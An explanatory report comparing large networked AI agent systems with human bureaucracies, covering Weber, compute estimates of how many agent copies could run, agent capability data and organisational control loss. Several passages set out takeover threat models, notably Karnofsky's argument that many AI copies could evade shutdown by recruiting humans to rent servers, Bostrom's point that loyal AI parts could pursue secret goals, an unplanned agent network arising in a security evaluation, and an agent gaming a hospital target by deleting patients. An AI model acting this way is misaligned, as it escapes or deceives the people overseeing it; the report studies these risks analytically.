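# Could a large networked AI system become more powerful than any human bureaucracy, and what would misalignment mean at that scale?

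## What would it mean for an AI network to be more powerful than a bureaucracy?

People exercise most large-scale power through organisations such as ministries, armies and companies. A tax office deals with tens of millions of households, and an army can move fuel and ammunition across an ocean, though nobody inside either could do the work alone or even keep track of all its details. AI developers now sell systems that do some office work, and they can run many copies of one system at once and let the copies message each other. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether a network of such copies could outdo the largest human organisations, and what would happen if it worked towards something its makers and users did not want.

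In this report, an agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so it can act on a task as well as answer questions. A networked AI system consists of many agents that can exchange messages and act on shared work, whether someone designed the network or the agents formed it. If its agents hold different roles and work towards a common goal, it is an AI organisation. A bureaucracy is a large organisation that runs on offices, written rules, records and a chain of command. The term is neutral here and covers banks and car makers as well as government ministries.

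Power is the ability to bring about outcomes, including against resistance. It requires resources and access as well as capability, which is what a system can do when someone gives it the task and the means. A retired general may know better than any serving officer how to run a campaign, but he can't run one because he no longer has troops to command.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. If a hospital asks an agent to shorten its waiting list and the agent deletes patients from the list, the agent is pursuing the hospital's aim by means the hospital would reject. A system of any size can be misaligned, but a misaligned agent with no power is mostly a nuisance to whoever runs it.

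### Why bureaucracies hold so much power

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) gave the classic account of how bureaucracy came to dominate. His wife Marianne published it after his death, in 1921–22, as part of *Economy and Society*. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, describe Weber's bureaucracy as an ideal type, a model that shows the features in pure form. They say its core is a body of trained, disciplined officials who work in a hierarchy, follow rules and treat cases impersonally.

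In the chapter "Bureaucracy" of that book, Weber explains how the parts of a bureaucracy work together. Rules give each office a fixed area of work and determine which commands it may issue. Officials train for that work and do it full time, so they get good at it. Higher offices supervise lower ones. Written files record what the office has done and decided, so a new official can continue where the last one stopped. Officials draw a salary, own neither their posts nor their equipment, and owe loyalty to the purpose of the office rather than to a patron.

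Weber compared bureaucracy to machine production and earlier forms of administration to hand work. States had previously relied on committees or on notables, men of standing who did public business part-time and often unpaid. Notables worked slowly and unsystematically, and committees had to settle conflicts between interests before they could act. A bureau of full-time officials under one head was faster and more exact than either and, for complicated work, often cheaper even than unpaid notables. It depended on good communications and a steady income, which for a state meant taxes. In Persia, the government ordered telegraph officials to report provincial events directly to the Shah, which gave the central government information that local authorities did not control.

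A bureaucracy's power belongs to whoever controls it. Officials serve the office and not a person, so they will work for almost anyone who takes charge. Weber noted that an occupying enemy need only replace the highest officials and the rest will carry on. When Bismarck resigned as German chancellor, he was surprised that the ministers he had made dependent on him kept running their departments as if nothing much had happened.

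Officials also have some power of their own against the minister or parliament they serve, because they have expertise that it lacks and can keep what they know secret. Weber thought this position was normally very strong, but he left open whether it was getting stronger. He did not think that being indispensable made officials powerful, since slave economies depended on slaves, who had no power.

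Both sides of this apply to AI. A network of agents that did exactly as they were told could make its owner, or a thief who took control of it, far more powerful. A misaligned network could instead produce results its owner would have stopped, and the owner, like Weber's amateur, may not understand the work well enough to notice.

### The largest organisations, and four measures

The armed forces of the United States are among the largest bureaucracies in the world. Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the budget request for fiscal 2026 sought 2,067,700 people in uniform across the active forces, the reserves and the National Guard, not counting civilian staff. For fiscal 2027 the president requested $1.5 trillion, the largest such request in history according to Lopez (2026), in *$1.5 trillion budget request prioritizes service members, modernization*. That is roughly $725,000 for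 each person in uniform, using the 2026 headcount. The figure is only a rough guide, because the request is not yet a budget and the money would also cover civilian staff, equipment and rebuilding the defence industry.

England's National Health Service has a workforce of similar size. It employed around 1.5 million people in August 2025, or 1.4 million full-time equivalents, according to The King's Fund's *NHS workforce in a nutshell*. The total includes ambulance crews and mental health staff as well as people working in hospitals and central bodies. The two organisations differ by less than a factor of two in headcount, but they are hardly comparable in what they could force on an unwilling opponent. The number of workers, human or artificial, therefore cannot answer the question alone, and four measures do better.

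Headcount is a rough measure of skilled work, meaning how much competent work a system finishes in a day and how good that work is. For people, one can start by multiplying staff by hours, but an estimate for AI agents requires the number of copies, their speed and the share of tasks they get right. Physical work counts toward the agents' total only if they have robots or human helpers.

Coordination is the degree to which separate pieces of work add up to a larger result. If a thousand agents each fix the same bug in a program, only one bug gets fixed. Human organisations need meetings and managers to coordinate, which slows them down, and instructions lose some of their meaning as they pass down the hierarchy. Whether AI agents would avoid these problems is a separate question.

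Resources are the money, computers, equipment and property that the system can direct. It matters whether the system owns them or only uses them, because an AI network on rented servers loses the servers when somebody stops paying for them. Weber's official doesn't own his equipment either, but the state he works for does, and it can use taxes to replace the equipment.

Authority or force covers decisions that people accept because of law or habit, and the physical means to make them comply. In Weber's account, an office carries a stable right to give commands, and rules govern the coercive means behind those commands. Agents hold no such offices, but they might gain authority indirectly, for example if an official signs whatever the network drafts.

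A system may rank high on one of these measures and very low on another. A constitutional court with a handful of judges and a small staff can stop a ministry with tens of thousands of employees. An AI network might write more software in a week than a large company's engineers write in a year, yet run on a single customer account that a clerk could close.

In the strict sense, an AI network is more powerful than a bureaucracy if it could bring about results that the bureaucracy was trying to prevent. A network that writes better reports at a tenth of the price is more capable, but that alone doesn't make it more powerful. Its capability could still matter a great deal, since people hand work and decisions to whatever does them well, but they can choose not to.

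The measures also help to analyse arguments about AI takeover. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argued that AIs with roughly human skills could be dangerous if there were enough copies of them. They could come to outnumber people and command more resources, and then acquire allies and weapons. He assumed for the sake of argument that the AIs would coordinate against humanity, and deferred the question of why they might. If people tried to switch off the servers, he argued, a large population of AIs would probably find a way round this, for instance by recruiting humans to rent servers for them.

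His case starts from a lead in skilled work and assumes that the AIs would coordinate. He then argues that these two advantages would give them resources, and that the resources would give them force. Each step is a separate claim, so good evidence that a company could run a very large number of copies does little to show that the copies would act together, and even less to show that they could hold a building against the police.

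### Where the idea came from

Norbert Wiener compared machines with organisations in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), before any AI agent existed. Wiener, a mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and he worried about two sorts of machine. One carries out its orders literally, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's horror story, which grants wishes in ways that ruin the person who makes them. The other learns and makes its own decisions, which need not be the ones people would have made.

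Wiener then extended the warning to "machines of flesh and blood", meaning bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations. He argued that when an organisation uses people as cogs, it matters little that they are human. On this view, something very like misalignment existed before computers, because an agency can follow its instructions faithfully to a result that nobody wanted.

Forty years later, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed several ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. One, suggested in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), was that large computer networks "and their associated users" might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. Vinge had the Internet in mind, and its intelligent parts were people. He thought the computer systems of his day would have collapsed under their own complexity if their administrators had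 not helped each other on Usenet, an early discussion network. He also proposed software that would let a team of people work as a "combination organism", but remarked that in politics it would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

A networked AI system in today's sense replaces most of those people with agents. Vinge gave no test for whether a network had woken up, but we don't need one to assess its power, since an organization such as a tax office can have power without being awake.

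The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a firmer definition in *Superintelligence* (2014), where a collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many general fields far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Existing systems include companies, states and the scientific community, so an AI network would have to far outperform these organisations as they are now. Bostrom distinguished this from a mind that does what a human does but faster, and from one that can do intellectual work humans could not do at any speed.

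Today's companies already have some of what he described. The LessWrong article *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that they can do intellectual work far beyond any one person, such as designing every part of a smartphone, provided that the work splits into pieces that one person can handle. But they lack speed. *Superintelligence 5*, the 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of an employee of a large chain of shops, who can react to a thief as quickly as anyone, while the thinking behind the chain's procedures and incentives may have taken months or years.

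The same guide lists advantages that digital minds would have over such organisations. Their owners could copy them at will, they might share memories, and copies could have the same goals because they are copies. Shared goals would remove much of the quarrelling that slows a committee down, whether or not the users would accept those goals.

Bostrom's definition leaves open what the smaller intellects are. In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo (2020) considered the case where each is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), able on its own to do the broad range of intellectual work that people do. He expected such collectives to appear because whoever trained one AGI would want to copy it to get more work done, and would connect the copies so that they could share what they learned. He compared this to how humans took the world from chimpanzees, which no single human was clever enough to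 do alone and which took millions of humans passing on what they learned.

Ngo distinguished a collective AGI from a single large system whose modules are trained together on one objective, and from a set of specialised AI services that link up to finish a task. A collective's members are similar, and each can fill many roles. They cooperate because it benefits each of them, and any of them might have large-scale goals of its own. They could also reorganise themselves, which the parts of a single trained system cannot easily do.

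Ngo did not claim to know whether all this makes a collective safer than a single AGI that could do the same amount of intellectual work. He thought the collective would probably be less single-minded, since its members' goals might conflict. But competition among the members could drive the group towards dangerous behaviour, and developers might struggle to correct it, because it is hard to tell which member's conduct produced a joint result. Ngo was writing in 2020 and presented these as arguments about systems that nobody had built.

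A commenter on the essay doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and many. The commenter suggested imagining that every cable between two groups of computers was cut, then asking whether each group would still pursue goals. By that test, copies of one agent on separate servers count as many AIs, even though they are the same program.

### One owner, many owners, or no plan at all

In the simplest case, one company or ministry runs all the agents. It writes their instructions, pays for the computers and can switch them off. This case comes closest to Weber's bureau under a single head. The meaning of misalignment is fairly clear here, because one can compare what the network does with what its owner and users intended. The arrangement also shares a weakness Weber saw in officialdom, which is that whoever takes control of the top controls everything below it.

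Agents that belong to different owners can also form a network. A shopper's agent bargains with a shop's agent, which places an order with a supplier's. Nobody runs the network or sets a common goal for it, so it resembles a market more than a bureaucracy. Each agent may do what its owner wants while the network produces a result that none of the owners would accept, for instance if thousands of trading agents read the same news and sell at the same moment. It is harder to say whose intentions such a network has violated, and stopping it may require agreement among many people who don't know each other. Ngo's point about competition applies most directly to this case.

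Agents can also form a network that nobody asked for, as about 1,200 of them did during a security evaluation in July 2026. They need little more than a place where one agent can write and another can read, such as a shared folder. This can happen even when one company owns all the agents. An outsider would normally look at a bureaucracy's assigned roles, files and supervisors to learn what it is doing, but nobody has set these up for an unplanned network. The owner has to discover that the network exists before anyone can measure it or stop it.

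## How many workers could one AI system have?

Training an AI model costs more than running a copy of it, but the developer trains it only once and can then run as many copies as its computers will hold. During training, computers run the model over many trillions of tokens (units of text, each about three quarters of an English word) and keep adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The trained model is stored as a large file. To run a copy, an operator loads the file into memory and has the model generate one token after another.

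A copy of a model that writes 50 tokens a second would need more than 600 years to write a trillion tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, because training also requires calculating how to adjust the model's parameters. So the machines that trained a model can run a great many copies of it when training ends.

### The arithmetic of copying

A short formula gives the number of copies:

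N = C / (2 × P × r × T)

N is the number of copies running at once, and C is the available computation, counted in arithmetic operations. P is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for each token (many models use only a fraction of their total). Each copy writes r tokens a second for T seconds. The factor of 2 is included because each active parameter requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per token.

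Suppose C is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, P is 100 billion, r is 50 and T is one year, or about 31.5 million seconds. These example values don't describe any particular model, though C is on the scale of a very large training run. One copy then uses 10¹³ operations a second, or about 3.2 × 10²⁰ in the year. Dividing C by the yearly figure gives about 1.6 million workers.

The 1.6 million copies would slightly outnumber the employees of England's National Health Service and equal about three quarters of the number of people in uniform in the US armed forces. The copies would work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so in hours alone they would match about 6.7 million employees.

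The answer moves in proportion to each input:

| Change to the example | Copies at once |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.6 million |
| Ten times the computation | 16 million |
| 1 trillion active parameters instead of 100 billion | 160,000 |
| 10 tokens a second instead of 50 | 8 million |
| Three months of work instead of a year | 6.3 million |
| Four attempts at every task | 400,000 |
| Chips deliver a fifth of the assumed operations | 320,000 |

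Slowing each copy to 10 tokens a second lets the system run five times as many copies, but together they write no more text than before.

The number of copies also depends on how long training takes. The example spreads the computation from one training run over a year, but a developer might finish training in 60 days. The same machines could then do about six times as much computation in a year, enough for nearly 10 million copies if the machines ran as efficiently as they did in training.

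In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky made this kind of estimate for a future system that could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. He assumed that it would arrive around 2036, that training would take 10³⁰ operations, and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the developer could instead run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky put this at over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He also thought the number could grow quickly, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

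Karnofsky assumed 2,000 times as much computation for training as the example does, and ten times as much to run each copy, so his answer is about 200 times larger. He based his forecast on the framework in Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computation human-level AI would need. He noted that Cotra meant her scenario of a single system from one huge training run as a bounding exercise, not a literal prediction.

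The compute needed to run each copy is the weakest of Karnofsky's inputs. *How large of an army could you make*, a post that used the same report, assumed 10¹⁷ operations for each second of human-level thought, a thousand times his figure. With that assumption, his calculation gives 300,000 copies instead of 300 million. The post itself estimated about a million copies in 2050, each working at 100 times human speed. Its 80% range covered three to six orders of magnitude, depending on the year.

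### Estimates from real hardware

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, based its estimate on hardware and models that already existed, whereas forecasts about human-level AI have to guess what it will cost to run. Epoch, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divided the amount of text OpenAI's models could generate in a day by the amount that counts as one person's day of work.

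Epoch estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. Epoch guessed that GPT-5 had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token would take 100 to 600 billion operations. It then checked the implied number of tokens against ChatGPT's traffic, about 4 billion messages a day, and settled on a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

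It is harder to decide how many tokens equal one person's workday. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would give OpenAI the equivalent of about 80 million workers. But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. On software tasks set by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for what takes a person an hour. At that rate, OpenAI had the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

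Epoch combined the two methods into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It noted that the world's largest employer had 2.1 million staff. But it warned that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because the estimate covered only tasks that AI could already perform.

The same conversion changes the worked example's figure of 1.6 million copies. A copy writing 50 tokens a second produces 4.3 million tokens in 24 hours. That is equivalent to 18 days of human thinking, or between half a day and five days of work on METR's tasks. The 1.6 million copies would therefore amount to between 0.9 million and 29 million workers, without accounting for which jobs they can do.

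A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the whole industry could run. They started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, because its supply limits chip production. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Li and Bye estimated that the same hardware could support about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model to run.

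No single company will have all the hardware in Li and Bye's calculation. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computation in 2025. A company with a tenth of the hardware in the calculation could run roughly 3 to 17 million frontier agents if it used every chip to run them. But it would also need chips for training and experiments, and Li and Bye caution that slow construction of data centres could delay the hardware.

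### What lowers the number and what raises it

Some of the losses come from how agents work. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it acts, and if it needs ten times as many tokens per task, the same hardware finishes a tenth as many tasks. Users often have an agent try a hard problem several times and keep the best result, which divides the number of useful workers by the number of attempts.

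Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch assumed that the chips running OpenAI's models achieved only 5–30% of their rated arithmetic speed. This share is usually lower when generating text than in training, because the chips must keep fetching parameters and stored text from memory. Using a chip's advertised speed in the formula therefore greatly overestimates the number of workers.

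Memory matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent needs the files it has opened and the steps it has taken each time it acts. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, more than 85% of the tokens that agents used came from text the system had already processed and stored, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Storing the text avoids most of the repeated arithmetic, but it takes up memory that could have served another agent, which the formula doesn't account for.

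Epoch has since built an index that does account for memory and the links between chips. It models agents that each hold 262,000 tokens of stored context and process about 1,000 new tokens per request. Even this index can overestimate capacity. When Epoch checked it with the Kimi K3 model, Nvidia's GB300 chip handled only about half the calculated load, according to the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

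The supply of parts and electricity also limits how many workers a system could have. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory to processor, held back chip production in 2025. The four largest chip designers used about 90% of the world's supply of both, but only 12% of its advanced processor dies. By January 2026 the world had AI chips equal to 15 million H100s. They needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At the same average power per H100 equivalent, the chips that Epoch thought OpenAI was using to run its models would draw more than 300 megawatts. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, now compares hardware by how many agents it can serve per megawatt.

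All these limits are changing, mostly in ways that allow more agents. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while raw arithmetic speed rose 2.6-fold. New Nvidia chips with more and faster memory account for much of the difference. Epoch expects growth to slow because the next generation of chips should bring a smaller improvement.

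Better software can also increase the number of workers. The cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on the five benchmarks Epoch examined. With a fixed budget, a company could use one year's saving to run about 13 times as many agents of the same ability, or it could spend the money on a better model and gain few or no extra copies.

### How many agents run today

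Companies have published only a few counts of the AI agents that work for them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released some in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. If that number held through nights and weekends, the agents worked as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees. Epoch estimated that the frontier AI laboratories together had on the order of 10,000 staff in 2025.

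Still, 30,000 is about 2% of the 1.6 million in the worked example. The gap shows how much of a company's theoretical workforce may be busy elsewhere, or may not exist because the company is using its chips for something else. It doesn't rule out the larger number, since Anthropic's count leaves out its other internal platforms and all the agents its customers run.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every day that a human researcher worked, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, puts the median researcher's usage in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, and the 90th percentile at $23,000. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, but the chips could otherwise have served customers.

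### Why copies are not yet colleagues

METR's best-known measure of AI agents' ability is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time, whereas an employer expects an engineer to complete most of the work. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. As Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the test, leaving METR too few harder ones to set a firm upper limit. The tasks were also self-contained and easy to check, while real jobs depend on other people and the goal may change halfway through.

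OpenAI's figures come from its own research work and are lower. From March to October 2026, the estimated share of tasks that agents finished unaided rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run models.

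OpenAI estimates that agents finish 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. If such a task were two shorter ones in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, agents would finish only about 21%. So failures don't compound that simply, perhaps because they cluster in certain kinds of work or because agents catch some of their own mistakes.

The other 65% can still create work for people, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* noted. If a manager could tell at a glance which results were good, they could throw the rest away, and failures would only raise the price of each good result. But if checking each result takes an expert an hour, a million copies would produce more than the company's experts could check.

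Giving one agent a bigger budget doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (July 2026) describes a test in which METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on speeding up the training of a small language model. The task came from a public contest in which volunteers had already made large improvements. People needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each further 1% improvement, though that figure is very uncertain. The best two models gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that agents were cheaper than people only on budgets below a limit, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. The test covered a single task, and stronger models have come out since.

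In November, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tried six models on real work from Epoch's staff. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that led Epoch's general index of AI capability. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

Agents that fall short of that standard can still change what a company achieves. METR also investigated Anthropic from the inside and concluded, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that capabilities there were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. A doubling is a large effect, but a laboratory that had really added tens of thousands of competent researchers might have expected more, unless a shortage of something else, such as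 chips for experiments, was holding them back.

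## What holds large organisations back, and would it hold back an AI one?

A thousand people rarely get a thousand times as much done as one person, and most companies stop growing long before they run out of people to hire. If the same limits apply to AI agents, an AI organisation could do less than we would expect from its number of copies, even when every copy does its own work well.

Economists often start from Ronald Coase's account of why companies exist. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that markets cost something to use, because a buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer who can tell staff what to do saves much of that cost. Coase argued that one big firm doesn't produce everything because organising work also costs something, and that cost tends to rise as a firm grows. Its managers have more kinds of work to arrange,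 in more places, and they make more mistakes about where people and machines would be most useful. A firm therefore grows until handling one more transaction itself would cost as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

### Why organising gets harder with size

Coordination gets harder as a group grows, partly because the number of possible communication channels grows faster than the number of people. If everyone in a group of n people may need to talk to everyone else, the group has n(n−1)/2 possible channels, since each person can pair with n−1 others and each pair counts once. Ten people have 45 possible channels, and a thousand people have 499,500.

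Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, give the example of a law partnership in which nobody is anyone's boss. The partners can help each other only if they know who has which expertise and who has time to spare, and in a large partnership it is hard even to find out whom to ask. It helps if someone collects this information and passes it on. If one person in a group of a thousand does this, the group needs only 999 communication channels, but every message goes through that person.

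That person can read only so much. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in context in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). He thought most of the cost of information fell on the recipient. In a passage reproduced in Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information Rich World* (2018), he describes asking friends to work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. An email to a thousand employees may take one minute to write, but if each of them spends a minute on it, that uses nearly 17 hours of the company's time. *Attention and Organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, discusses how companies try to steer this scarce attention through control systems, communication, governance and incentives.

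Employees also have their own aims, such as an easier week or a bigger department. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, using "agent" in the older sense of anyone who acts for someone else. An owner can hire supervisors to watch the workers, but supervisors can shirk too, so they also need supervisors. A firm with enough layers might be expected to spend more on supervision than it earns.

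Calvo and Wellisz showed in 1978 that this doesn't follow. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, explains their model, in which supervisors check on people at random and the firm docks the pay of anyone they catch shirking. If this arrangement is profitable enough with one layer of workers, the owner can repeat it at every further layer, and profit grows without limit. The result depends on workers being unable to predict the checks. If they know exactly when someone is watching, they work only at those times, and the owner's own working hours limit the size of the firm.

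In 1986 Jean Tirole added the difficulty that a worker can bribe a supervisor to hide evidence. The owner then has to reward supervisors for disclosing it, or give workers weaker incentives so they have less to gain from a bribe. Mookherjee thought collusion probably helped explain why larger organisations tend to be less productive, but economists still had no workable model in which collusion determined the size of a firm.

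Even honest employees may know things that head office cannot use. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central planning of whole economies, but his reasoning also applies inside a large company. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A shipper, for instance, makes a living from knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Such facts soon go out of date, and statistics lump together items whose differences may matter for the decision. Hayek therefore wanted the "man on the spot" to make decisions, using prices to take account of conditions elsewhere. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

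### Williamson's model of control loss

Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) combines limited attention and unreliable communication in one mathematical model. It draws on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings. A drawing of an owl had become a recognisable cat by the time 18 people had redrawn it, each from the previous version. People in the chain were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

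A large organisation works similarly, because orders travel down through its layers and reports travel up. Williamson, quoted by van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, says that control loss, the share of a leader's intention lost on the way, would occur even if subordinates had exactly the same objectives as their superiors, though conflicting objectives make it worse.

In the simplest version of the model, every manager has s subordinates (the span of control), and the organisation has n levels, counting the head as the first. The bottom level then has s^(n−1) workers. At each step down, subordinates carry out a share α of what their superior intended. These shares multiply, so a share α^(n−1) of the workers' effort serves the head's aim.

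With a span of 10 and six levels, 100,000 workers work under 11,111 managers, including the head. If α is 0.9, 59% of the workers' effort serves the head's aim. If α is 0.99, the figure is 95%.

Another level multiplies the workforce by s but also adds managers and another round of losses. Williamson looked for the number of levels that makes profit as large as possible:

profit = P × (αs)^(n−1) − total wages

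P is the price of what one perfectly directed worker produces, after the cost of materials. Managers at each level earn β times as much as the people below them. Suppose that P is twice a worker's wage, β is 1.5 and s is 10. These are illustrative numbers, but they show how strongly the result depends on α:

| Share kept at each step (α) | Most profitable number of levels | Workers at the bottom | Effort that serves the head's aim |
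|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 10,000 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 11 | 10 billion | 60% |
| 0.99 | 53 | 10⁵² | 59% |

Raising α from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the best size for a firm from that of a large company to more workers than there are people alive. At 0.99, the best size is more workers than there are atoms in the Earth. Something else, such as a lack of customers, would stop the firm's growth first. So a fairly modest improvement in communication can make control loss irrelevant as a limit on size.

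As the last column shows, better communication barely changes the share of effort that serves the head's aim, because an owner who wants the most profit keeps adding levels until the losses are about as large as before. The organisation ends up enormously larger and slightly worse controlled. An owner could choose a smaller, better controlled organisation, but would make less profit.

It is uncertain how far real organisations behave like this. Mookherjee notes that Williamson took α as given and did not explain where the losses come from. Canbäck says in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (2003) that researchers rarely study the managerial disadvantages of size and that many observers doubt they exist.

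Control loss also seems to depend on what a superior is trying to control, a difference that a single α for the whole organisation hides. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* reports, from 2,363 questionnaires in 215 departments, that control over results passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while control over behaviour (how people work) showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. Local conditions seemed to determine how managers supervised behaviour.

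Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn went further than Williamson and argued that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. They simulated a boss and an honest, obedient worker over 100 rounds of decisions. The boss asks the worker for information, and the quality of her questions depends on what she already knows, so one misunderstanding can lead to worse questions and then to worse answers. In eight of ten runs, her control collapsed suddenly and did not recover. An earlier version of the simulation produced no such collapse, which appeared only when they assumed that distortion grows disproportionately as the boss loses touch with reality. They cite psychological experiments to support this assumption but accept that the model proves nothing by itself.

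### The case that AI organisations would escape these limits

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) argued that most of these costs would disappear if a company's workers were AGIs, perhaps copies of one system, that all tried to do what its chief executive wanted. Nobody would need to audit them or design bonuses for them, and they would have no reason to hide information from each other. Large firms already have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales, and Dai expected those advantages to prevail once the cost of coordinating people no longer offset them. On efficiency grounds alone, he saw no reason why copies of a single AGI shouldn't run the whole economy.

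A reader of the post pointed to a similar passage in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote that the parts of an AI system need not have different preferences from the whole, so it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe. He added that this loyalty would make it easier for the system to pursue secret goals over a long time.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on technology and history, described such a company in more detail in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines Google with an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai cannot oversee some 200,000 employees, but copies of the AI version could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the company's software and handle every negotiation. Google could also copy whole teams that had worked well together and assign them to a thousand projects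 at once.

Patel's AI executive, a central model called "mega-Sundar", would also send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned. It could do this by sharing summaries, changing its parameters directly, or exchanging the numbers that models compute internally instead of text. Patel expected this to end miscommunication almost entirely. He thought spending $100 billion a year on computation for the central model might be worthwhile, since one good strategic decision could be worth billions. He was describing future systems able to do almost anything a person can, and was only 25% confident that his description was roughly right.

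Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found Dai's argument compelling but objected that it covered only some of the problems large organisations face. In the discussion below Dai's post, he distinguished conflicting interests from the difficulty of moving information between parts of an organisation that know different things. He said that when he worked in large companies, the company's plan was so large and complicated that he couldn't easily understand it, even though he was not at odds with the company. A perfectly loyal AI worker might have the same trouble.

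Dai replied that the company could avoid much of this communication by splitting into divisions that each work like a separate firm. A chief executive would step in only on the rare occasions when the divisions could gain by coordinating. Shah worried that divisions of one company would no longer compete, so nobody would learn from which ones failed. Dai suggested keeping separate accounts and closing divisions that lost money, but Shah pointed out that this is hard if each division has a monopoly and the company has nothing to replace it with.

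By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicting interests hold organisations back more than the difficulty of moving information does. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had told him that people with identical values can still coordinate badly. Neither had measurements to settle the matter. They agreed that the argument would probably not hold for a collection of specialised AI services, which could have conflicting objectives much as human departments do.

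### Which limits would remain

Copying AI workers comes closest to removing the problem of conflicting aims among them. It also makes control loss and the number of communication channels easier to manage, but it helps much less with local facts that nobody has recorded.

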